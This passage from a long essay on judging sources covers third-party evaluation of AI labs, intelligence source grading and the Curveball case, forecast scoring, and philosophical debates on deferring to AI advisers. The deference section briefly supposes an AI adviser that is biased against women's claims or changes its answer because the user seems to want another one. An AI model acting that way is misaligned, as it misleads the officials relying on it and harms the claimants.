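- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to test. It can report which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of its report. Since 2020 the FAA has chosen which Boeing employees may act on its behalf, whereas OpenAI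 can reject the people who would assess it.

Apollo's staff may publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it fell well short of what Altman had promised.

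### Auditors and the European Commission

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

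An experiment in India suggests that it matters who picks and pays an auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. A second team can repeat a pollution reading fairly easily, but it could repeat an auditor's tests of an AI model only if the developer kept the same version of the model available.

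The European Commission is the only body discussed here with legal power over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). It can also demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine the model and fine a company for misleading answers.

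| Power | FDA, for drugs | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the product off the market until the maker proves its case | Yes | No | No | No, but can restrict or withdraw it later |
| Shape the tests | Can reject a weak design | Runs its own assessments | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Can run its own evaluations |
| See the evidence | Results for every patient | Extensive, but not unrestricted | Selected material, more if OpenAI agrees | Can demand documents and access to the model |
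| Punish false statements | Yes, through the courts | No | No | Yes, by fines |

The White House auditors have none of these powers by law, and what they see will depend on their contracts.

European law requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need permission to release a model. The Commission therefore has to find a reason to act, as the FDA did before 1962, but without the 60 days the FDA had to review a drug before it went on sale. The law also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but it cannot publish its findings about that model or stop OpenAI from using it.

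## Grading sources and keeping score: intelligence analysis

An intelligence service has much less power over an informant than a drug regulator has over a company. It usually cannot inspect the place where he says he worked or fine him for lying, and another country may control access to him. The analysts who use his reports have seldom met him and often do not know his name. They combine the notes of the officer who questioned him with intercepted messages and satellite pictures, and write an assessment. Policymakers see little of this material, so they depend on analysts they cannot check, and the analysts depend on sources they cannot check either.

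Reformers of intelligence work want people to record how much each source can be trusted, and later to count how often the agency's assessments matched events. The officer who collects a report grades the source separately from the claim. The analyst considers rival explanations and states how probable the conclusion is.

An agency is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A minister can take such an agency's figure as the probability that a claim is true, without seeing its sources, and act once the figure reaches her threshold, which might be 90%. Forecasts are easier to score than testimony in court, because one can check whether a predicted war broke out by June.

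### Grades for sources and grades for claims

NATO countries grade human sources with a letter and a number. The system is often called the Admiralty code, after the British naval staff who developed it.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
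| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter roughly reflects the source's track record, and the number depends on how well the claim fits with other information. The grades are separate because a habitual liar may report something that a satellite picture confirms (E1), and an excellent source may pass on an absurd rumour (A5). F is the right grade for a new informant with no record and does not mean the source is bad.

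To use a grade in a decision, the reader has to turn it into a probability. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites unpublished research in which 82 intelligence experts, on average, gave an A1 report a 93% chance of being true, a C3 report 61% and an F3 report 53%. The 53% is sensible if the claim was about as likely to be true as false before the report arrived. It would be far too high for an unknown informant's claim that a coup will happen tomorrow, because coups are rare, and the grading code has no instruction to allow for that.

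Analysts have more trouble with mixed grades. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), David Mandel and colleagues showed every combination of letter and number to small groups of 25 and 27 analysts in separate experiments. The further apart the letter and number were, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent each analyst was when the same grade came up again. The code keeps the letter and number separate to allow for grades like E1 and A5, but its users interpret those grades least consistently.

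### Curveball

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. The Senate's intelligence committee (2004) and a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) later reconstructed what went wrong.

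Curveball told German intelligence that he had worked on factories mounted on trucks, and that an accident at one of them had killed 12 technicians in 1998. The Germans refused to let American officers question him. They sent the US Defense Intelligence Agency nearly 100 reports of what he said, and the agency circulated them without investigating him. The agency's collectors thought it was up to analysts to decide whether the claims were credible. The analysts could judge him only by the reports, which were detailed and technically plausible.

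Only one American official, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, met Curveball before the war. When they met in May 2000, the official noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke good English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In February 2003 the official read a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's upcoming speech to the United Nations and emailed his doubts to a superior. The superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said".

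Other warnings had no effect. In the autumn of 2002 a German official told the head of the CIA's European division that Curveball was unstable and might be making things up. Officers in the division said they had passed this on, but the CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy denied hearing it. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that the trucks Curveball had described would have had to take out of one site. Analysts decided the Iraqis had put it there to deceive them.

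Powell told the United Nations that an eyewitness had described the factories and that three other sources supported his account. One was another asylum seeker, who provided a single report and later took it back. Another was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had sent out a notice about him but had not withdrawn his original report, and nobody kept his claim out of the speech. The number of Curveball's own reports probably made his account more convincing too, since 100 documents look like a body of evidence even when they all rely on one man.

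After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started working on the programme. American agencies withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied.

A strict grader would probably have given Curveball an F, because nobody on the American side had the means to judge him. Several people had voiced or written down doubts about him, but those doubts did not reach the people relying on his claim, and Powell's audience heard only that he was an eyewitness. A grade protects a policymaker only if every summary of the claim includes it.

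### The American standards and their probability words

Congress responded in 2004 with a law that requires the agencies to review the quality of their analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, then issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards. Intelligence reports must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, and consider alternatives. They must also be relevant to their readers, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgements, make accurate judgements, and use visual material where it helps. Under these rules, the 2002 assessment would have had to state that its claim about mobile factories depended mainly on one man whom no American intelligence officer had been allowed to question.

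The directive also fixes what probability words mean:

| Terms an analyst may use | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also say how much confidence they have in the basis for a judgement, but not in the same sentence as the probability. An analyst might write that a ceasefire will probably hold until June, then say in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one informant. If she wrote "we have low confidence that the ceasefire will probably hold", a reader could easily take her to mean that it will probably collapse.

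Such misreadings have had serious consequences. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave an invasion by Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then measure how much information such words lose. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made about world events, rounded each to the midpoint of the range a word would cover, and scored the forecasts again.

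Rounding forecasts to the directive's seven bands increased the average error by only 0.7%. Rounding to three levels, as if the forecasters had said only "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence, increased it by 11.8%. Vague language hides the most information when it comes from the best sources. The best forecasters' error rose by 6.1% with seven bands and 236% with three. They had often been nearly certain and right, and a three-level scale turns a forecast of 98% into one of 83%.

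The small loss from seven bands assumes that readers know the bands and take the middle of each, which they may not do, as the Canadian research below found. Agencies have long known about the problem, and the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main products as early as 1976. The scale is still in dispute. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece, calls for one that suits both analysts and readers better.

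ODNI also requires the agencies to review samples of their reports against the nine standards. Such a review can show that an analyst discussed alternatives and described the sources, but not that she was right. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) tested whether reports that better met the standards were also more accurate. They graded 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces on seven of the nine standards and checked whether the predicted events had happened.

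Reports with higher total grades contained somewhat better forecasts. The correlation between a report's grade and its forecast error was −0.36, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. But the grades for describing sources, separating facts from assumptions, considering alternatives and being relevant had no significant relation to the accuracy of the probabilities. Students wrote the reports from public sources, so the result may not hold for professionals with secret ones. It is still awkward for the directive, because two of those four standards, on sources and on alternatives, are among the most relevant to the Curveball affair.

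### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Agencies also try to improve how analysts reason. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought analysts settle on an explanation too early and then notice mostly what supports it. His remedy, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), became one of the best-known techniques in American and British training. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and adds up only the negative ratings. She then treats the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

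An analyst in 2002 could have applied the method to Curveball. The ratings here are only illustrative:

| Evidence | He saw the factories | He invented them |
|---|---|---|
| His reports are detailed and technically plausible | +2 | 0 |
| He wants asylum in Germany | 0 | +2 |
| A wall blocks the route his trucks would take | −2 | +1 |
| A defector also describes mobile laboratories | +1 | −1 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

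The table favours the explanation that Curveball invented his account, mainly because of the wall. In the next step of Heuer's method, the analyst checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings, and here it does. If she decides, as the real analysts did, that the Iraqis built the wall to deceive satellites, its rating changes from −2 to 0 and the table favours Curveball's account. If she then learns that the defector is a fabricator and deletes that row, the two explanations tie. The method shows which two facts she should investigate, but it can't establish whether the wall is a decoy.

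Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, object that under this scoring an explanation strongly supported by four pieces of evidence and strongly contradicted by one ranks below an explanation with almost no support and one mild objection. Heuer's rule resembles Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. However, Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, whereas hardly any single fact could refute the claim that Iraq had a weapons programme. A statistician would instead ask how much more likely each piece of evidence is under one explanation than under the other, and would count evidence both for and against.

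The table also has no place to record links between pieces of evidence. If three defectors had repeated one rumour, each would get a row that counted against invention. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated facts as independent.

### Tests of the technique

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the method and had to use it, while the other half could work as they liked. All read about a detained man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. They learned each tribe's size and what share of its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities that the man belonged to each tribe, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

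The analysts who used ACH missed the right probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, and the others missed by 21. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that ACH improved accuracy. Both groups' probabilities added up to far more than 100%, with totals averaging 177% for the ACH group and 154% for the others. ACH users were much better at rating which characteristics were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

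In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) analysed the written notes from the same experiment, so their results do not independently confirm its findings. Analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence on whether ACH made analysts less likely to favour their first idea, and thought it might increase inconsistency and error. Most of the analysts who were free to choose a method drew up a similar table anyway, so the experiment partly compared Heuer's rules with analysts' own ways of using a table.

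Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with less exact evidence, which addresses the possible objection that analysts never receive exact percentages about a suspect's tribe. In their study, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using a background check with words such as "likely" and reports from informants with grades such as A1 and F3. ACH again brought no benefit. Its users were slightly less consistent when the same case came up with the roles reversed.

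The ACH users also gave too much weight to worthless reports. An informant no more accurate than a coin toss still had about 30% as much influence as a perfectly reliable one. At that rate, three informants of unknown reliability could roughly cancel out one excellent source. Powell's extra sources could have had the same effect on an analyst who knew their grades. The participants were not analysts, though, and had only a brief introduction to the method.

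A 2024 follow-up questioned whether analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to cure. Researchers gave completed tables to 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, and worked out from their answers which evidence they had used. About 66% had weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% had relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% had relied only on contrary evidence, as Heuer recommends. Nearly all who weighed both sides changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence alone did so, and that group is too small for the exact proportion to mean much. In a companion experiment with 161 university staff and students, people were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone when the explanations ran down the side of the table instead of across the top, where Heuer puts them.

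None of these experiments lasted for weeks or involved a team, and a table may help colleagues see where they disagree. But the agencies adopted the technique because it seemed sensible, and there is still no good evidence that it makes analysts more accurate.

### Averaging and correcting the answers

Mandel and colleagues got much more accurate answers from the same 50 analysts by adjusting and averaging their probabilities afterwards. They first made each analyst's probabilities add up to 100%. If an analyst had given 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, they subtracted five points from each. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, 61% less than at the start. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts, so an agency would need only a few.

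Some of this improvement is unimpressive. A person who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have missed by 13.5 points, and the typical analyst did worse than that even after the correction. Averaging also reduces the error of random answers, because it pulls them towards 25%. But the average of the analysts' answers was more accurate than giving each tribe 25%, and it ranked the tribes better as more analysts were added, which did not happen with random answers. The analysts therefore knew something about the tribes, and averaging removed some of the noise that had hidden it.

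Averaging is also practical because nobody needs to know which analyst is right. It works less well when the analysts share a mistake. For example, averaging the estimates of fifty people who had all read Curveball's reports would have produced a very stable but wrong answer.

### Scoring 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Most intelligence agencies do not know how accurate their forecasts are. Their analysts seldom express probabilities as numbers, few agencies record whether forecasts came true, and some managers may prefer not to find out. A Canadian government unit that assessed the Middle East and Africa was an exception. Between 2005 and 2011, its 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts in internal drafts, though the versions that ministers and officials read expressed them only in words.

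For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) had two outside experts determine which of the predicted events had occurred. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Of the 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes could score, 94% gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. The forecasts' Brier score, a measure Rahman and colleagues also used to grade debate judges, was 0.074, where zero is perfect. Giving every event a probability equal to the overall frequency of such events would have scored 0.240.

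The Canadian analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in a study by Philip Tetlock. The comparison is not quite fair, because Tetlock set his experts' questions and the analysts mostly chose what to predict. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts also did better because, unlike Tetlock's anonymous experts, they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Colleagues also usually saw the forecasts before they went out.

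The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. The correction that worked best pushed every probability away from 50%, using the formula

*t* = *f*^2.2 / (*f*^2.2 + (1 − *f*)^2.2),

where *f* is the original forecast and *t* the corrected one. A forecast of 75% becomes about 92%. Our minister who waits for 90% would have ignored the first figure and acted on the second. The correction reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes chose the exponent to suit these same forecasts, however, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records. A reader who already allows for an agency's caution would also correct the figures twice.

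The score covers less than half of the judgements in the analysts' reports. Of the 3,881 judgements, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and the rest were explanations or conditional predictions. Only 1,943 of the forecasts had a numerical probability, because the others used words such as "could" or "might". About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were left out because the forecast was too vague, or events too mixed, to say clearly whether it had come true. A few more were dropped for technical reasons. When Mandel and Barnes put these unclear cases back in and treated them as uncertain, the Brier score was still below 0.1, so the good result does not come from leaving them out.

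The lack of scores for explanations is a bigger gap. Curveball's claim that Iraq already had mobile weapons factories was about the present, so it would probably not have counted as a forecast. Without the invasion, analysts might never have found out whether it was true. An agency could have an excellent forecasting score and still be wrong about a source like Curveball.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and added new analyses. They again found that the forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident, whether or not the analysts had used numbers. But accuracy fell substantially when readers applied their own interpretations of the probability words. If analysts used "likely" to mean 75% and a minister read it as 55%, the minister would not get the benefit of their skill. Mandel and Irwin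 recommend that agencies state probabilities as numbers in their reports and routinely track the accuracy of their forecasts.

### AI in intelligence work

American intelligence agencies are now fitting AI into these procedures. In March 2026 ODNI was preparing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). Federal News Network reported that the agencies' sourcing standards already cover how officers should cite material from AI, including generative systems. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, written while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, refers analytic bias in AI to Directive 203, which also covers bias in human analysts.

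A citation shows that a model produced a statement, but the reader also needs something like a grade. Under the Admiralty code, a new model should get an F, meaning its reliability cannot be judged, until somebody has tested it on the task. The number, which rates the credibility of the information, would be just as hard to assign, because a model that has read an informant's report cannot confirm it. Someone who asked a model to summarise Curveball's file might get a fluent page on Iraq's mobile factories, with no hint that all 100 documents went back to one man. But a model with access to the right files might be better than people at tracing every claim to its origin and checking whether anyone has since disowned the source, which is tedious work that people failed to do in 2003.

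Reviewing AI-written reports against Directive 203 may not reveal much. A language model can easily add a paragraph on alternatives, use the approved probability words and describe its sources in the proper form. The Dutch trainees who got better grades for sources and alternatives did not give more accurate probabilities, even though they had done the work themselves. A model's paragraph on alternatives may have had no influence on its conclusion.

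Scoring is more promising. An agency could require a model to give a number and a deadline with every forecast, which would remove the "coulds" and "mights" that spoiled some of the Canadian data. It could also run the same question many times and average the answers, although averaging would not remove an error the model makes every time. People would still have to decide what had happened, often after waiting months, and they might never learn whether claims about what a hostile government already has were true.

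## Deferring to the better-informed source

Suppose an intelligence agency has scored forecasts by an AI adviser and by its own analysts for two years, and the adviser has been right more often. An analyst now disagrees with the adviser about whether a ceasefire will last until June. The view closest to Hardwig's is that she should set her own opinion aside and pass on the adviser's, because her score already reflects her training, sources and feel for the region, and it is still lower than the adviser's.

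### The case for replacing your own judgment

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) gave this view its best-known form. She calls someone an authority on a subject if a conscientious person would let them "stand in for" himself or herself in finding the truth about it. An object or even a strategy can qualify, so an AI adviser could too. When an authority believes a proposition p, Zagzebski argues, that fact "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", which philosophers call preemption. She modelled it on Joseph Raz's account of political authority, in which two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator have agreed to follow the ruling, so they can't weigh it against their own opinions of who was right.

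The argument for preemption rests on track records. If an adviser is right more often than you are, any compromise between its answers and yours will tend to make you less accurate. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which an adviser is right 95% of the time and an official 70%, and suppose their errors are independent, so that the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong:

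| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 665 | 285 |
| Adviser wrong | 35 | 15 |

The official and the adviser disagree on 320 questions, and the adviser is right on 285 of those, or about 89%. If the official always defers, she gets 950 right. If she follows her own opinion in every tenth disagreement, she gets 925 right, and if she does so in every second one, she gets 825.

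She would gain by overruling the adviser only if she could pick out the disagreements in which she is likely to be right. The odds against her are about eight to one, so she needs some sign that is more than eight times as common when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. Strong confidence is seldom that informative. In 1989 Robyn Dawes and colleagues reviewed research on a similar choice, between clinicians' own judgment and a statistical formula for predicting, for example, which patients would be dangerous. The formula was more accurate than the clinicians, and letting them make exceptions for special cases made its predictions worse.

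The assumption of independent errors makes little difference here. If all 50 of the adviser's mistakes fell on questions the official gets right, the adviser would still be right in 300 of 350 disagreements, or 86%. If they all fell on questions she also gets wrong, it would be right in every disagreement. It matters much more that 95% is an average. Suppose an adviser checks 10,000 benefit claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and correctly judges 95% of both the honest and the fraudulent ones. It catches 95 frauds but also flags 495 honest claims, so about five in six of the claims it flags are honest. An official who has heard only that the adviser is 95% accurate might act on all of them. The calculation also assumes that somebody has measured both accuracy rates, and nobody has done that for claims about what made a particular marine ill.

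Even where the figures hold, they count against preemption in one respect. When the official and the adviser agree, they are right in 665 of 680 cases, or 98%. When they disagree, the adviser is right in 89% of cases. The official's own opinion should therefore change how confident she is, but never her answer. This helps explain why Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, found preemption especially hard to accept when a person and an authority already agree.

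Confidence matters when one error is worse than the other, as for the drug official who needs a 90% probability that a drug is good before she approves it. If good and dangerous drugs are equally common, and the adviser calls a drug good while she calls it dangerous, the probability that it is good is 89%, so she should refuse it. If she had replaced her opinion with the adviser's, she would have put the probability at 95% and approved the drug.

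Grundmann defends preemption on the grounds that a layperson who recognises an expert knows that the expert has more evidence and reasons better from it, so using her own reasons could only pull her away from the better answer. The argument holds if the expert has already taken account of everything the layperson knows, because her dissent then adds no information and the probability stays at 95%. It fails if the adviser has only read the file and the official has met the claimant. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, concluded that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together.

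### Lange's four exceptions

Lange agrees that users should normally defer to an AI system with a proven advantage, but wants them to treat its output as one reason among others. He worries more about preemption with AI than with human experts. A user impressed by a system's record may assume it has already considered whatever she knows. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis no longer has medical reasons for her belief. Specialists who always defer may also lose the skill to notice when the system fails. In the example above, the official's 70% would drift towards 50%, where her dissent would be worthless.

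He would have the user withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which testers have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she defers, so in most cases she reaches the same conclusion as she would by following Zagzebski. Defenders of preemption also allow exceptions. They accept, for example, that a patient whose doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills a day should find another doctor. In practice, how well deference works depends a good deal on whether users can recognise such exceptions.

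If the government used an AI adviser to assess Camp Lejeune claims after testing it only on kidney cancer claims, an official would see that a Parkinson's claim fell outside the tested domain. She might not realise that a kidney cancer claim with handwritten records from the 1970s did too. Karnatak and colleagues point out that generative AI can do well on one task and fail on a similar one, and that users may not know when they have moved between them. A single official would find bias even harder to detect. If the adviser undervalued claims from women, each refusal might look reasonable, and only someone who compared thousands of them would find the pattern.

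She can easily notice that another source disagrees, but she also has to know how reliable that source is. If both advisers are right 95% of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the second is right only 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the first's, the first is right in 83% of their disagreements.

She is in the best position to handle evidence of her own. If a claimant mentions on the phone that he worked at the base's fuel depot, she can add this to the file and ask the adviser again, as Lange suggests. But if the answer changes, she may not be able to tell whether it changed because of the new fact or because she seemed to want a different answer.

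Lange concluded that few current systems would meet his requirements, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice the exceptions. He thought certain medical-imaging systems came close, because they do one narrow job, have gone through clinical validation and let doctors second-guess odd results. A hospital has to arrange most of this in advance, because the doctor looking at the scan can't do it herself.

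### Levy's case for better institutions

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that philosophers should stop advising novices on how to choose between experts. He accepts that criteria such as Goldman's distinguish good experts from bad ones, but he thinks novices lack the expertise to apply them properly in disputes that persist.

A novice trying to judge whether experts agree independently would have to know how far they ought to rely on each other. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and ignores lines of research that her colleagues have abandoned. Only someone who knows the field well can say how much of this reliance is healthy, and the right amount may differ between linguistics and glaciology. Funding is also hard for a novice to interpret. Tobacco companies paid for sound research into rare causes of lung cancer other than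 smoking, and Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why their money was corrupting when public grants were not.

Track records often don't help either. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Even experts disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates. One study attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries to it, while others have found that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to read, people usually use it to settle the dispute. So the disputes that still trouble novices are mostly ones where track records don't help.

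Philosophers say that an expert who judges a question outside their field is "trespassing", and they regard such judgments as unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who picks the winner of a dispute between experts is doing much the same thing with even less knowledge.

Levy accepts that people use the criteria, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the mainstream universities will trust people with their degrees, and someone who trusts a news channel that casts doubt on climate change will trust the well-qualified guests it invites. Doubters have been able to cite people with impressive credentials, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Telling the channel's viewers to check credentials would achieve little, because the guests have them.

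Levy would therefore put the effort into institutions, so that the signs of trustworthiness people already respond to match actual reliability. He compares this to how government rules, trade associations and stock exchanges took over from personal reputation when societies grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally.

Levy's argument is most convincing for public quarrels in which each side disputes the other's evidence. It is weaker for an agency that can test an AI adviser on thousands of questions with known answers before relying on it. The people who would build his institutions are also mostly novices, and they would have to decide whose reliability the signals should reflect. But unlike a juror, they can take years to decide, hire people from rival camps and correct their mistakes.

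### Cheng's consensus rule

In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes that judges and jurors defer to the scientific community on scientific questions. A jury would decide whether the relevant scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than judging the causal question itself. It would then have to treat the community's belief as an established fact.

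Cheng uses a case about a nicotine patch to show what is wrong with the present system. Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, was ready to testify that the patch had contributed to a man's heart attack. In 1996 an appeals court upheld a ruling that excluded his testimony. Richard Posner, a judge who had taught law at the same university, wrote the opinion and criticised Fozzard's medical reasoning. Cheng calls this bizarre and asks whether anyone would let Fozzard correct Posner on a point of law.

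Requiring deference to experts has a legal precedent. In the 1940s a California jury found that Charlie Chaplin was the father of a child, although blood tests had ruled him out. The commissioners who draft model laws for the states responded with an act requiring courts to follow the experts on such tests whenever they all agreed.

Cheng's rule resembles *Frye*, but *Frye* only lets a judge screen out methods that a field does not accept. The jury can still disbelieve the testimony that remains. *Frye* also keeps out testimony on questions that scientists have not settled, so the claimant usually loses. Cheng would leave those questions to the jury, as now. Lawyers would prove a consensus with official reports, systematic reviews, and experts who testify about what their colleagues believe.

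Cheng accepts that the consensus will sometimes be wrong. Doctors dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers for years, and the two won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. But a jury in a two-week trial could not have picked them out from everyone else with an unorthodox theory. Cheng also rejects an exception for communities that seem obviously mistaken, citing the research on clinicians who overrode a formula.

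Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer, objected that courts would argue endlessly over which expert community is relevant. If the claim is that a drug causes heart attacks, should the jury ask what cardiologists believe or what epidemiologists believe? Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) reply in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* that arguments about the science are just as endless. But they expect the parties to hire experts to fight over the consensus, and doubt that jurors could sort this out. They would have the judge settle it at a pretrial hearing, because judges see many such disputes and may get better at resolving them. If the judge found no consensus, the *Daubert* rules would still apply.

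Fields that validate themselves are a more serious problem. Cheng admits that his rule would not have stopped bite-mark or handwriting experts while nobody outside their fields was criticising them. Even the 1989 article in which Michael Risinger and two colleagues attacked handwriting comparison would not have been enough. He points out that courts did hardly any better under *Daubert*, and says that the examiners would have lost their claim to deference once the major scientific reviews of 2009 and 2016 showed that other scientists disagreed.

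That is historically fair, but it understates the harm the rule could have done. Under *Daubert*, a jury could at least disbelieve the bite-mark examiner. For facts specific to one case, Cheng suggests that jurors could ask which method the field accepts and then defer to the expert who applied it. Under that approach, a judge in 1995 could have told a jury to accept an examiner's match between the defendant's teeth and a bite mark.

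A court could have avoided this by asking research statisticians instead of bite-mark examiners, but only if it had known that statisticians were the right people to ask. Grundmann thinks laypeople should trust a scientific consensus only as long as science keeps to its own standards, such as open competition and critical testing. They should stop when they learn that it has failed to meet those standards, as Soviet biology did when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics. Bite-mark comparison would probably have failed this test too, though jurors would have needed an outsider to tell them so.

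### When only AI systems can assess the claim

Suppose an AI system analyses millions of medical records and reports that a solvent causes kidney cancer, based on a pattern too complicated for any epidemiologist to follow. If a court asked epidemiologists whether the solvent causes kidney cancer, they would say they did not know. Under Cheng's rule, the jurors would then have to decide, although they know less than anyone else involved.

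Asking other AI systems instead would repeat the mistake the court made with bite marks. Grundmann points out that laypeople cannot use agreement among experts to identify the experts, because they first have to know whose agreement counts. Agreement between AI systems would likewise mean little until somebody had shown that the systems were reliable on claims of this kind.

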